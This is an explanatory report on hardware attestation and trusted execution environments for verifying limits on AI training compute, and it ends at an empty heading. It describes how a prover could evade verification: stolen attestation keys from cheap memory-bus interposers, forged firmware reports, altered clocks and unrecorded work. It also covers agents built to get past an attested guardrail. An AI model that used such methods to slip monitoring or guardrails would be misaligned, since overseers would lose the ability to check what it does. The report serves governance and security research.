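# Hardware roots of trust for AI compliance: trusted execution environments, guarantee processors and tamper-evident clocks

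## What a hardware root of trust is and what must hold for an attestation to be believed

A hardware root of trust is the small part of a computing device that the rest of the device depends on but cannot check. It consists of some circuits, some secret keys and the first code that runs when the power comes on. Phones, laptops and servers have contained one for years, mostly to keep out malicious software. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that an AI developer could also use the root of trust in its own chips to prove to an outsider what those chips did.

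The chips in question are AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, which do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The number of operations used to train a model is a rough proxy for what the model can do, so lawmakers have written rules around it. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked by a later order in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, US and British approaches and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

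Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow two terms from computer security. The prover, which may be a company or a government, operates the chips and makes a claim about them. The verifier, which may be a regulator, a rival state or an international body, checks the claim. Usually neither wants to show the other everything. The prover wants to protect its model weights and training data. The verifier has secrets too. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and that a prover who sees the test early can train a model to pass it. A signed statement from the hardware is attractive partly because it can be as short as "below the limit".

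### The claim

Take a prover with 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Accelerators spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so assume that the run uses 40% of that capacity. The fleet then performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

and reaches a limit of 10^26 operations in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. Each chip's share of the limit is 10^22 operations. The prover claims to have stayed below the limit.

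Proving that no forbidden training run took place is hard, because good evidence about one modest run does not exclude a second, undisclosed one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a system called flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which would fit AI chips with a small auditable processor and a protective enclosure. They address the problem of undisclosed runs with compute accounting, in which the prover accounts for every job on its chips, shows that none of them contributed to a forbidden run, and shows that the jobs and idle time together add up to the data centre's total computing capacity over the period.

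### Hashes, signatures and secure boot

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same one. A verifier who knows the hash of an approved program can therefore recognise that program from a hash of a few dozen bytes. When a device includes the hash of its code or data in an attestation, engineers call the hash a measurement.

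A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can compute a signature from the hash of a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. For attesting its devices, NVIDIA (2025) specifies SHA-384, which produces 384-bit hashes, and signatures on the elliptic curve P-384. Ansari relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if engineers have to retire an algorithm built into hardware, they have to replace the chip as well. An attestation therefore also depends on its algorithms staying secure for as long as the chip is in use.

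A public key alone doesn't identify a device, because a prover could generate thousands of them. The manufacturer therefore signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Certificates usually form a chain, in which each one authenticates the key that signs the next. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a six-level chain in the BlueField-3, a network processor. The first three certificates come with the device's software image, and the fourth goes into write-protected memory during production. The device generates the rest when it boots, and the last one certifies the key that signs attestations.

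Secure boot uses signatures to ensure that a device runs only approved firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. The first code, fixed in the chip, checks the signature on the next piece of software before starting it, that piece checks the one after, and so on. The chip vendor normally approves the firmware, though Baker and colleagues think a verifier who distrusts the vendor could perhaps approve it instead. Rollback protection stops a device from running old firmware, which may have known vulnerabilities but still carries a valid signature. *Part II* of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes devices that compare the firmware's version number with a number in secure memory and will not run anything older. A stored number that can only go up is called a monotonic counter.

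Secure boot keeps bad software out but gives outsiders no information. They need remote attestation, in which the device signs its measurements with an attestation key and someone elsewhere compares them with approved values. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for this on accelerators that handle valuable model weights, so that a remote party can check how a chip booted without trusting the computer around it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, sets out the general architecture in *RFC 9334*. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party acts on the result. In compliance checking, the verifier and relying party will often be the same organisation, while the attester sits on the prover's premises.

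### One attestation from nonce to signature

Suppose the verifier wants a report on one of the 10,000 chips. A developer set out the sequence for NVIDIA's Hopper generation in a question on the company's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* With a few details filled in, it goes like this:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the prover's server.
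2. Driver software on the server passes the request to a management processor on the accelerator.
3. That processor gathers the measurements, adds the nonce and signs the package with the attestation key.
4. The server sends back the signed report together with the chip's certificate.
5. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer and asks an online service whether the manufacturer has revoked any link in it. The service's answer carries a nonce too, as NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains, so that nobody can replay an old "good".
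6. The verifier checks the signature on the report against the public key in the certificate, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values for approved versions.

The prover's server handles every message in this exchange, but it can't pass off an altered or old report. Changing even one digit makes the signature check fail, and an old report contains the wrong nonce.

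Nothing in this report counts operations, though. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using signed meters for that. Before metering starts, the device generates its key pair and the verifier gets the public key. The chip then counts clock cycles or some other sign of activity and signs the count. Ideally the counting happens inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. In the running example, the verifier would add up 10,000 signed counts and compare the sum with 10^26. Or the devices could add the counts among themselves, as Petrie and colleagues envisage, and release only the conclusion that the sum is below the limit.

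### Verification, enforcement and two kinds of cheat

If the sum comes to 1.1 × 10^26, the verifier has caught a violation, but the chips are still running. Verification shows what a chip did, while enforcement prevents it from doing what is forbidden. Baker and colleagues distinguish the two and cite the nuclear precedent, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and then mostly refers apparent breaches to states. Attested software is a form of verification. Petrie and Aarne note that a TEE makes the record of a job hard to falsify, but a developer can still run other software that keeps no record. Enforcement requires a mechanism in the chip that can halt it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes such a design, aimed at unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Even verification needs somebody to act on the result. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation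 in the age of AI* (2026) warns that attestations do nothing for security if the verifier files them in a log that nobody reads.

How strong the hardware has to be depends on whether the prover would cheat covertly or openly. A covert adversary breaks a rule only if the breach is likely to stay hidden. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests. An overt adversary breaks the rule openly, for example by quitting a treaty and prying the chips open. A tamper-evident casing, which shows traces of interference, deters a covert adversary as long as inspectors visit to check it. It is useless against an overt adversary, who does not mind being caught. Stopping one requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which detects the intrusion and disables the chip before the attacker gets control.

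For verification alone, the main concern is a prover who cheats covertly. If a prover openly defies the verifier, the verifier already has its answer, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Ansari draws on the IAEA to argue for a similar standard, under which hardware must reveal tampering but need not be impossible to tamper with. This standard is easier to meet, but it is still demanding when the prover is a state. Harack considers today's commercial TEEs probably good enough for commercial models but would not bet on them against a determined United States or China.

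### Seven conditions

The operator of the 10,000 accelerators, then, says that it stayed below 10^26 operations, and if it is lying it wants to keep the lie hidden. For the verifier to believe the claim on the strength of signed reports, seven things have to be true:

1. The signing key exists only in a genuine device.
2. The measurement covers the code and data that mattered.
3. No work escaped the record.
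4. Random values were unpredictable to the prover.
5. The times are right.
6. Nobody altered the device.
7. The factory built the chip as designed.

A dishonest prover needs only one of these conditions to fail and will target the one that is easiest to break. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that a verification regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance of catching one at its weakest point.

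A valid signature shows that somebody with the matching private key signed exactly this message. The check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, so it does not test whether the message is true or whether any of the seven conditions holds.

The first requirement is that the prover cannot extract the attestation key. If the prover copies the key to a laptop, the laptop's signatures pass the same check as the chip's, and the prover can use it to sign any count. Designers often assume this requirement is met. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) grants its adversary full physical control of the host machine but assumes the adversary cannot forge attestation signatures. This is a reasonable way to define a research problem, but a verifier cannot simply assume that signatures are unforgeable.

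Measurements can also be accurate and still omit what a verifier needs. The forum account of the Hopper sequence mentions two, one of the driver and one of the chip's firmware. From a perfect report of these, a verifier would know which driver was loaded but nothing about the training code, the dataset or the number of operations. Even a measurement of the right program is only a fingerprint, which the Trusted Computing Group considers meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit of the code. The verifier also needs a current list of approved fingerprints, a dependence that *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) names alongside trust in the vendor. O'Gara and colleagues add that a secure signing module can work flawlessly on corrupted input. For example, if the meter undercounts, the module will still sign the result.

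A truthful attestation can still leave out other work. An operator might attest to one run of 200 days and 6.9 × 10^25 operations, which is well within the legal limit. Over 289 days, the unused 60% of the fleet's capacity amounts to another 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A second job could not use all of that, since chips idle for technical reasons, but even part of it could matter. The operator might also own chips that it never declared. Measurements from outside the chip only partly close this gap. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses NVIDIA A100 chips to estimate how much hidden computation a power reading fails to rule out. The estimate was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity in the worst case, and 0.059 times under the tightest restrictions considered, which included a verifier who can re-run the declared work.

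A verifier needs unpredictable nonces to know that a report is fresh, and a reliable clock to know which period it covers. A prover who can predict the nonces can have the chip sign answers in advance while it runs approved software, then load something else and submit each answer when it is requested. An unpredictable nonce prevents this, but it proves only that the chip signed after the verifier asked, not when the work was done. If the verifier calculates total operations from running time and average speed, an operator whose chips ran for 295 days but whose clocks show 250 would report 8.6 × 10^25 operations after performing 1.02 × 10^26.

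Physical interference can undermine these checks. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage during the signature check. On an unprotected chip, the check can wrongly succeed, and the unapproved firmware runs. *BARE-AI* (2026), a design for an on-chip monitor that guards a model's weights against bit-flipping attacks, explicitly excludes three threats from its guarantees: attackers who get past secure boot, attackers who probe the chip's wiring, and malicious circuits inserted during design or manufacture.

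That last possibility is a real concern between states, because a state subject to verification may also help to design or manufacture the hardware, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could confidently rule out the subtle flaws it might introduce. A circuit hidden in the design would be in all 10,000 accelerators, each signing its false count with a genuine key and certificate, whereas a single altered accelerator can misstate only its own share, about a ten-thousandth of the total.

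## Trusted execution environments and what their attestations prove

If a chip is genuine and nobody has copied its attestation key, the verifier can trust the signature on its reports. The verifier still has to find out what the measurements cover and whether the operator did other work that does not appear in any report. The answers to both questions depend on the trusted execution environment, the part of the chip that gathers the evidence.

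### How a processor shuts out its owner

Chipmakers designed most TEEs for cloud computing, where customers run software on somebody else's machine. A program called the hypervisor divides that machine into virtual machines that behave like separate computers. Ordinarily, the hypervisor and anyone who controls it can read and change everything inside them.

SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors, removes this access. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a small separate processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. Circuits in the memory controller encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. A hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory gets only ciphertext.

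Encryption alone would not rule out tampering. Suppose a virtual machine keeps a running total of the operations its accelerators have performed. The operator could save the encrypted block of memory that holds the total and restore it a month later. The virtual machine would decrypt the old block without detecting the change.

SEV-SNP keeps a table with an entry for every 4 KB block of memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the block, the address that machine uses for it, and whether the machine has accepted it. The processor checks the table before the hypervisor can write to a block, and rejects the write if a virtual machine owns the block. The hypervisor can reassign the block, but this clears the acceptance mark. When the virtual machine next reads that address, the processor raises a fault, and properly written software then shuts down.

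TEEs were not designed for compliance checking. A cloud customer uses a TEE for protection from the operator, but in compliance checking the prover is the operator and usually the customer too, and a verifier somewhere else relies on the TEE. Asad and colleagues point out that AMD's design treats the hosting company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, but assumes it will not physically attack the silicon. A prover who wants to cheat has the machine in its own building and no reason to refrain from such an attack, and researchers have already broken commercial TEEs with physical attacks.

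### Intel, AMD and NVIDIA compared

Intel's SGX dates from 2015 and isolates part of a single process. A developer moves the sensitive code into an enclave, which even the operating system cannot read. Intel's later design, TDX, isolates a whole virtual machine, as SEV-SNP does. Existing software can run in it with few changes, but the verifier has to trust an entire operating system, not just one small program. TDX still needs SGX. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), Intel supplies two SGX enclaves that help produce and certify TDX attestations, so a serious flaw in SGX could undermine those attestations.

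NVIDIA brought confidential computing to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. They found that the GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine on a CPU that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent.

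| Design | Isolated unit | Memory protection | Location of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | An enclave within one process | Encryption of the enclave's memory outside the processor | Inside the processor, with root secrets in its fuses |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Encryption with a temporary key for each virtual machine | Memory key in the processor; attestation key in an SGX enclave, certified through Intel |
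| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Encryption with a separate key for each virtual machine, plus the ownership table | Memory key in the security processor and memory controller; attestation key derived from fused secrets and firmware versions |
| NVIDIA H100 | A protected region of the GPU's memory and the engines that use it | A firewall around the region; encryption of traffic to and from the CPU | Identity key in the GPU's fuses; attestation key derived from a fused secret and firmware measurements |

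Because AMD's attestation key depends on the firmware version, a verifier can refuse signatures from firmware with known flaws.

The CPU and GPU communicate over PCIe, a connection that an operator could tap. Neither can read the other's protected memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts data and places it in an ordinary shared buffer. The GPU then fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. Results return the same way.

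Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that they do, and that the Hopper H100 does not. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe Blackwell's memory as firewalled and unencrypted. They cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only an H100, and their own finding that matrix multiplication on a Blackwell B300 runs at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. That result is consistent with a firewall, but fast built-in encryption might produce much the same speed. The difference matters if a prover can open the chip's package and tap the memory inside, an attack that Gu and colleagues leave out of scope because it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

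### Several GPUs and the cost in speed

Large training runs need thousands of GPUs, and confidential computing across even a few of them is recent. NVIDIA's first software releases for the H100 allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, assigns a complete set of connected GPUs to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic to the CPU but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A cloud customer might accept unencrypted NVLink traffic, but a verifier has more reason to worry because the prover has physical access to those links.

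Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic and supports groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang ran confidential groups of two GPUs side by side and measured 510 GB/s between the GPUs in a group. The Fabric Manager, which runs on the host, programs the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that the virtual machine cannot attest either this software or the routes it sets.

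Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the cost in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same jobs on the same server of eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and then off:

| Workload | Loss from confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a model, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| Running a model on one GPU, unmodified software | about 35–39% |
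| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | about 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | about 24% |

Running in a trusted execution environment hardly slows a GPU's arithmetic, but it does slow communication. The encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds every time the CPU gives the GPU a new piece of work, which adds up in software that issues hundreds of small commands. Encryption also takes 10–18% of NVLink's bandwidth, which slows training because the GPUs constantly exchange updates. Yin and Wang recorded larger losses on a B300, 13–27% across several models, though mostly from single runs. In one test, changing a single software setting recovered 57% of the loss.

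None of these figures includes traffic between servers. The 10,000 accelerators in the running example fill 1,250 servers of eight GPUs each. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. If each training step took 13% longer and nothing else slowed down, the fleet would need 327 days instead of 289 to reach 10^26 operations. The real figure would probably be higher. A new standard, TDISP, would let GPUs and network cards join the TEE directly, and Linux added the first parts of the necessary support in February 2026.

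### A joint CPU and GPU attestation

The sequence below follows Gu and colleagues for the GPU and Asad and colleagues for an AMD processor. TDX works similarly.

1. The CPU hashes the virtual machine's initial contents as it loads them: firmware, operating system kernel, start-up disk image, kernel settings and the starting state of the processor. Each hash incorporates the previous one, so the final value depends on every block, its address and the loading order.
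2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. Secure boot admits only signed firmware, and a firewall hides the GPU's control registers from the host. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100, the share of register addresses that returned real values fell from 7.94% to 0.02%.
3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The two derive from it the keys that protect their traffic.
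4. A checking program, also inside the virtual machine, collects the GPU's chain of five certificates. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and asks NVIDIA's online service about revocations.
5. The program obtains the GPU's signed report, which has room for 64 measurements of firmware and configuration.
6. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values and compares them with the report. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.
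7. The virtual machine requests a report from the CPU. SEV-SNP provides 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill as it likes, enough for a hash of the verifier's nonce and the GPU's report together.
8. The remote verifier checks the CPU's signature and certificates, compares the virtual machine's measurement with the approved image, and checks the 64 bytes.

In this arrangement, the remote verifier does not need to examine the GPU's certificates. It can accept the checking program's result because the CPU's report identifies that program. If the prover can forge a CPU report, it can substitute a program that approves any GPU or falsely reports that one is present. A remote service can reduce this dependence on the CPU's report by examining both the CPU's and the GPU's reports itself. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes Intel Trust Authority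 as offering this combined check.

Even then, only the CPU's attestation identifies the workload, because the GPU's measurements cover just its firmware and configuration. The driver in the virtual machine holds the session keys, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine controls what the GPU receives. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection as well.

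Gu and colleagues found a smaller weakness in the channel that carries management commands to the GPU. NVIDIA encrypts the commands but leaves most of their metadata in plain text, and a hostile host can alter it to repeat, reorder or drop commands. A log of those commands inside the virtual machine might then differ from what the GPU received. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata too.

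### Workload certificates

SEV-SNP's launch measurement can show that a virtual machine started correctly, but Asad and colleagues note that it excludes whatever the machine loads after booting, such as files from a disk or code from the network. Training code and datasets would normally be loaded this way, so two virtual machines with identical measurements could train entirely different models.

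The remedy is to have measured software take further measurements. In TDX, as *SoK* (2025) describes, four registers can record the virtual machine's state after launch, and an AMD virtual machine can put a hash in its 64 free bytes. The underlying logic is simple enough to write down. Let *f* be a public program that takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s* and produces a result:

r = f(x, s)

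The TEE signs two values. One is *m*, the measurement of *f*, and the other is

d = Hash(x, r)

The verifier recognises *f* from *m* and can read *f*'s code to see how it computes *d*. If the signature is valid, *r* is what *f* produced from *x*. For a training run, *x* could contain hashes of the dataset and settings, and *r* could contain the hash of the finished weights. The verifier then learns that these weights came from that dataset without seeing the weights or the dataset.

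Baker and colleagues call such signed statements workload certificates. Some would link a trained model to its code and data, and others would link generated text to a model and a prompt. A chain of certificates could then document a model's history. A limited open-source version already exists. The full proposal needs secure boot on the AI chips and on the CPUs beside them, so that approved system software controls every job.

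Under this plan, the prover first declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software then tests the declaration by examining what happens inside the cluster. For example, chips in a training run repeatedly exchange and combine updates, so data that the prover labels as weights should take part in those exchanges. Checking only what enters and leaves the cluster would not be enough, because a prover could hide forbidden weights inside output that looks harmless, and the cluster may generate some of its own training data.

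The software could run these tests itself, let the verifier run secret tests inside a TEE, or sign a log to be examined later on computers that both sides trust. Safety evaluations of the model could be run in the same three ways. But recognising code and data that the prover has deliberately disguised remains unsolved, and Baker and colleagues list it among the main research challenges for on-chip verification. Until someone solves it, a certificate gives firm evidence of the files' hashes but weaker evidence of what the files were for.

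### When attested code runs as declared

An experiment with AI agents shows that a valid attestation can fall far short of proving the claim a user cares about. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) addressed the risk that developers may advertise a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's actions or answers, without running it. The researchers put a public guardrail inside a wrapper program in an Amazon Web Services TEE. The TEE measured the wrapper before the developer loaded a private agent into it. With each answer, the user could get an attestation that covered the wrapper's code, the question and the answer.

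Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100, and verification detected the change every time. The TEE lengthened response times by 34% on average. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second.

The guardrail itself was much less reliable. One of the two they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test data. An honest developer could therefore present a valid attestation for an answer that the guardrail should have stopped. A dishonest developer could study the guardrail's code, which users have to be able to inspect, and design an agent that gets past it. The measurement also doesn't cover the agent, because the TEE measures the wrapper before the agent arrives. If the wrapper lets the agent execute commands, the agent might bypass the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues suggest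 accepting only agents that consist of prompts, with no executable code.

The language models in the experiment, including Llama Guard, ran on outside services. The attested wrapper specified which service it would call, but the user had to trust that service to run the right model.

These failures require no change to the measured code, but an attacker can also compromise code after the TEE has measured it. The launch measurement in SEV-SNP is fixed once the virtual machine starts, and the GPU's report identifies firmware that loaded earlier. If somebody exploits a bug an hour later and takes control of the program, the next attestation can still contain the same values. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". Software vendors usually worry about outside attackers, but a dishonest prover could choose an approved program with a known bug and attack it on its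 own machine.

Control-flow attestation tries to detect this as it happens. Engineers map all the legitimate paths through a program. Extra instructions record the path the program takes, and the verifier compares it with the map. The technique began on CPUs, and a prototype on a small embedded NVIDIA board extends it to GPU code and to the points where the CPU launches that code. The prototype catches attacks that leave the loaded files untouched, but a training cluster is far larger and faster than that board. The map also contains no information about the data, and a training program can follow the same paths whether its dataset is permitted or forbidden.

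### Work outside the record

A TEE can show that a particular job ran inside it, but not that the hardware ran nothing else. On the H100, the operator can switch confidential mode off, and the change takes effect when the GPU next resets. The operator could attest to a permitted job on Monday, then switch the mode off, reset the GPU and train something else on Tuesday. The training would produce no attestation, and Monday's would still be true.

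Baker and colleagues start by making the approved software hard to avoid. A firmware update might permanently remove the option to turn secure boot off. Alternatively, the chip could contain a counter that goes up with every clock cycle it runs without approved firmware, which would expose Tuesday's job even though it produced no certificate. To stop a prover from simply deleting certificates, they offer four proposals:

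- **Secure storage.** The chip keeps a permanent count of the certificates it has issued, for example by burning tiny fuses. If a signed reply to a fresh nonce gives the count as 40 and the prover hands over 39 certificates, one is missing.
- **Secure memory.** The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary memory and proves that it never lost power. The verifier could send it a password at start-up and ask for it back later.
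- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate includes the computing time the job used, which supplies the figures for the accounting that Petrie and colleagues propose.
- **Offline licensing.** The chip sends in its certificates periodically and restricts its own functions if no confirmation comes back.

The first two rely on the approved software to count or store the certificates, so they cannot catch work done without it. Licensing is the most forceful of the four, but it lets whoever issues the licences disable the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the prover's own chips could issue the licences while the verifier only monitors them, so the verifier would see every licence but could not refuse one.

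Compute accounting can reveal unreported work of any kind, provided the verifier knows how many chips there are and the prover claims to have kept them busy nearly all the time. The 10,000 accelerators provide 69.4 million chip-hours over 289 days. If the certificates add up to 62 million, the missing 7.4 million hours are enough for about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the fleet's usual efficiency, which is more than the EU's threshold for a single model. The prover might say that the chips were idle, and the verifier would need other evidence to test that. The hours have to come from a clock that the prover cannot adjust, and an operator who overclocks its chips gets more operations out of each chip-hour.

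A prover could also mix chips that follow the protocol with chips that don't. The non-compliant chips might pass data around the cluster without logging it, or a malicious CPU might send unrecorded instructions to a compliant GPU. Baker and colleagues propose that compliant chips require a certificate from every chip they work with, or that the CPU in charge list all of them in the job's certificate. Neither measure would detect a separate cluster that the prover never declared, because its chips would be missing from both the certificates and the total that the verifier checks them against. Their scheme treats finding such clusters as a separate task, and they suggest methods including satellite images, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

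## What happens when an attestation key is stolen

Certificates and chip-hour totals are worth checking only if the key that signs them has never left the chip. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted such keys, or the secrets that chips derive them from, from Intel and AMD server processors. The equipment was cheap, and one attack did not require opening the server.

A prover with a copied key can sign any report while doing the real work on an unprotected machine. In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe TEE.fail, an attack in which they extracted a key from an Intel processor. They then ran jobs on a GPU outside any trusted execution environment and still passed the check for NVIDIA's confidential computing. They did this without stealing an NVIDIA key, by presenting a genuine GPU attestation from another computer as their own and using a forged Intel attestation to hide the substitution.

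### How far one key reaches

The manufacturer's certificate normally ties an attestation key to one chip's identifier. If the verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip, a thief can use one stolen key to sign reports for a thousand machines. If the verifier instead keeps a list of the prover's declared chips and expects a separate report from each, the thief can fake reports for only one chip on the list. With an accelerator's key, the thief could hide only that accelerator's work, but with a CPU's key, the thief could hide the work of all eight GPUs in its server.

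Stealing a key shared by a whole product line would do far more damage, because the verifier could not tell which machine had signed. Withdrawing the key would also disqualify every uncompromised machine that uses it. Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts, had a similar weakness because every validating node kept the same master key in an SGX enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which broke confidentiality for the entire network.

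The worst case is the theft of the manufacturer's signing key. The thief could certify chips that never existed, or certify a second key for a chip on the verifier's list, so the list would no longer help. The manufacturer would have to create a new root key and issue new certificates for every chip in use.

A government might get much the same power by legal means. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the vendor knows each chip's attestation key or the secret behind it. In the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an employee of the blockchain company Ritual speculates that the US could force Intel or AMD to hand over particular machines' keys with a national security letter, a demand for records that includes a gag order. If so, the United States could forge its own treaty compliance reports without physical access to the chips.

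### Three attacks on the memory bus

The three attacks that researchers disclosed in September and October 2025 all target the memory bus, the wires between a processor and its memory chips. Server processors encrypt what they send over these wires, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker watching the wires cannot read a value directly but can see when it recurs, which can be enough to work out a key if the attacker knows something about the program.

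Intel's earlier SGX processors for PCs prevented this by varying the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel switched to a weaker scheme to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. AI workloads need memory on that larger scale.

Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the board only reads the signals passing through it, while in Battering RAM it interferes with them so that the attacker can reach protected memory through another address. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and KU Leuven gives its cost.

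| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to an Intel server with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the motherboard of an Intel or AMD server with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | The ability to read and write SGX-protected memory; a breach of SEV-SNP's protection | Out of scope; Intel recommends an integrity mode on newer processors |
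| TEE.fail | Physical access to an Intel or AMD server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | The Intel key that certifies SGX and TDX attestation keys; signing keys from software in an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |

Before TEE.fail, published estimates put the cost of tapping the memory bus at around $170,000, and companies that relied on TEEs often argued that only a well-equipped laboratory could do it. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The Ritual essay puts the attack time at about 15 minutes, compared with up to 45 for WireTap.

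The attacked machine had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. The attackers used its key to forge a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements. The report passed verification at the same level, so even a verifier that required fully patched machines would have accepted it.

AMD's attestation key did better against this attack because it stays inside the security processor, whereas Sakurai points out that Intel's designs hold theirs in main memory. On an AMD Zen 5 system, Chuang and colleagues instead took a signing key belonging to ordinary software inside a confidential virtual machine. Stealing such a key could still ruin a compliance scheme if, for example, a metering program in the virtual machine used it to sign its counts. AMD had already added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the signals on the wires.

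Battering RAM also got around AMD's fix for BadRAM, an attack that some of the same researchers published in 2024. BadRAM made two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD responded with a check for such overlaps when the machine starts, but Battering RAM creates the overlap once the machine is running.

### The root secret on AMD's Milan processors

A software-only attack compromised AMD's attestation keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root secret of EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

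AMD had designed its keys so that somebody who broke old firmware could not pass it off as new. The chip starts with a root secret, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

s_(i−1) = Hash(s_i)

Firmware version 10 gets a secret derived from s₁₀, and the chip erases the values for higher versions. Hashing s₁₀ gives s₉, but nobody can reverse the hash to get s₁₁. A verifier who insists on version 11 should therefore be safe from an attacker who controls version 10. The scheme fails if the attacker gets s₂₅₅, which is enough to calculate the secrets for every version.

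Shen and Qin got the secret by combining two weaknesses. A known flaw in how the chip loads old firmware let them run their own code on the security processor. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that store the secret but had not properly blocked it from writing to them. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to reinstall old firmware, which the server's owner can do remotely. The attack requires no special equipment and lets the attacker forge a valid report for any firmware version.

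AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on later firmware. When Shen and Qin reported the second step in April 2026, AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the second step depends on the first.

A firmware fix is a weak answer when the attacker owns the processor. A prover can restore the 2021 flaw by reinstalling the old firmware, because the boot code in the silicon accepts old versions and AMD cannot change it. Once the prover has the secret, it can forge reports that show the latest firmware. The verifier's best option is probably to refuse evidence from Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

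### Outside the promise

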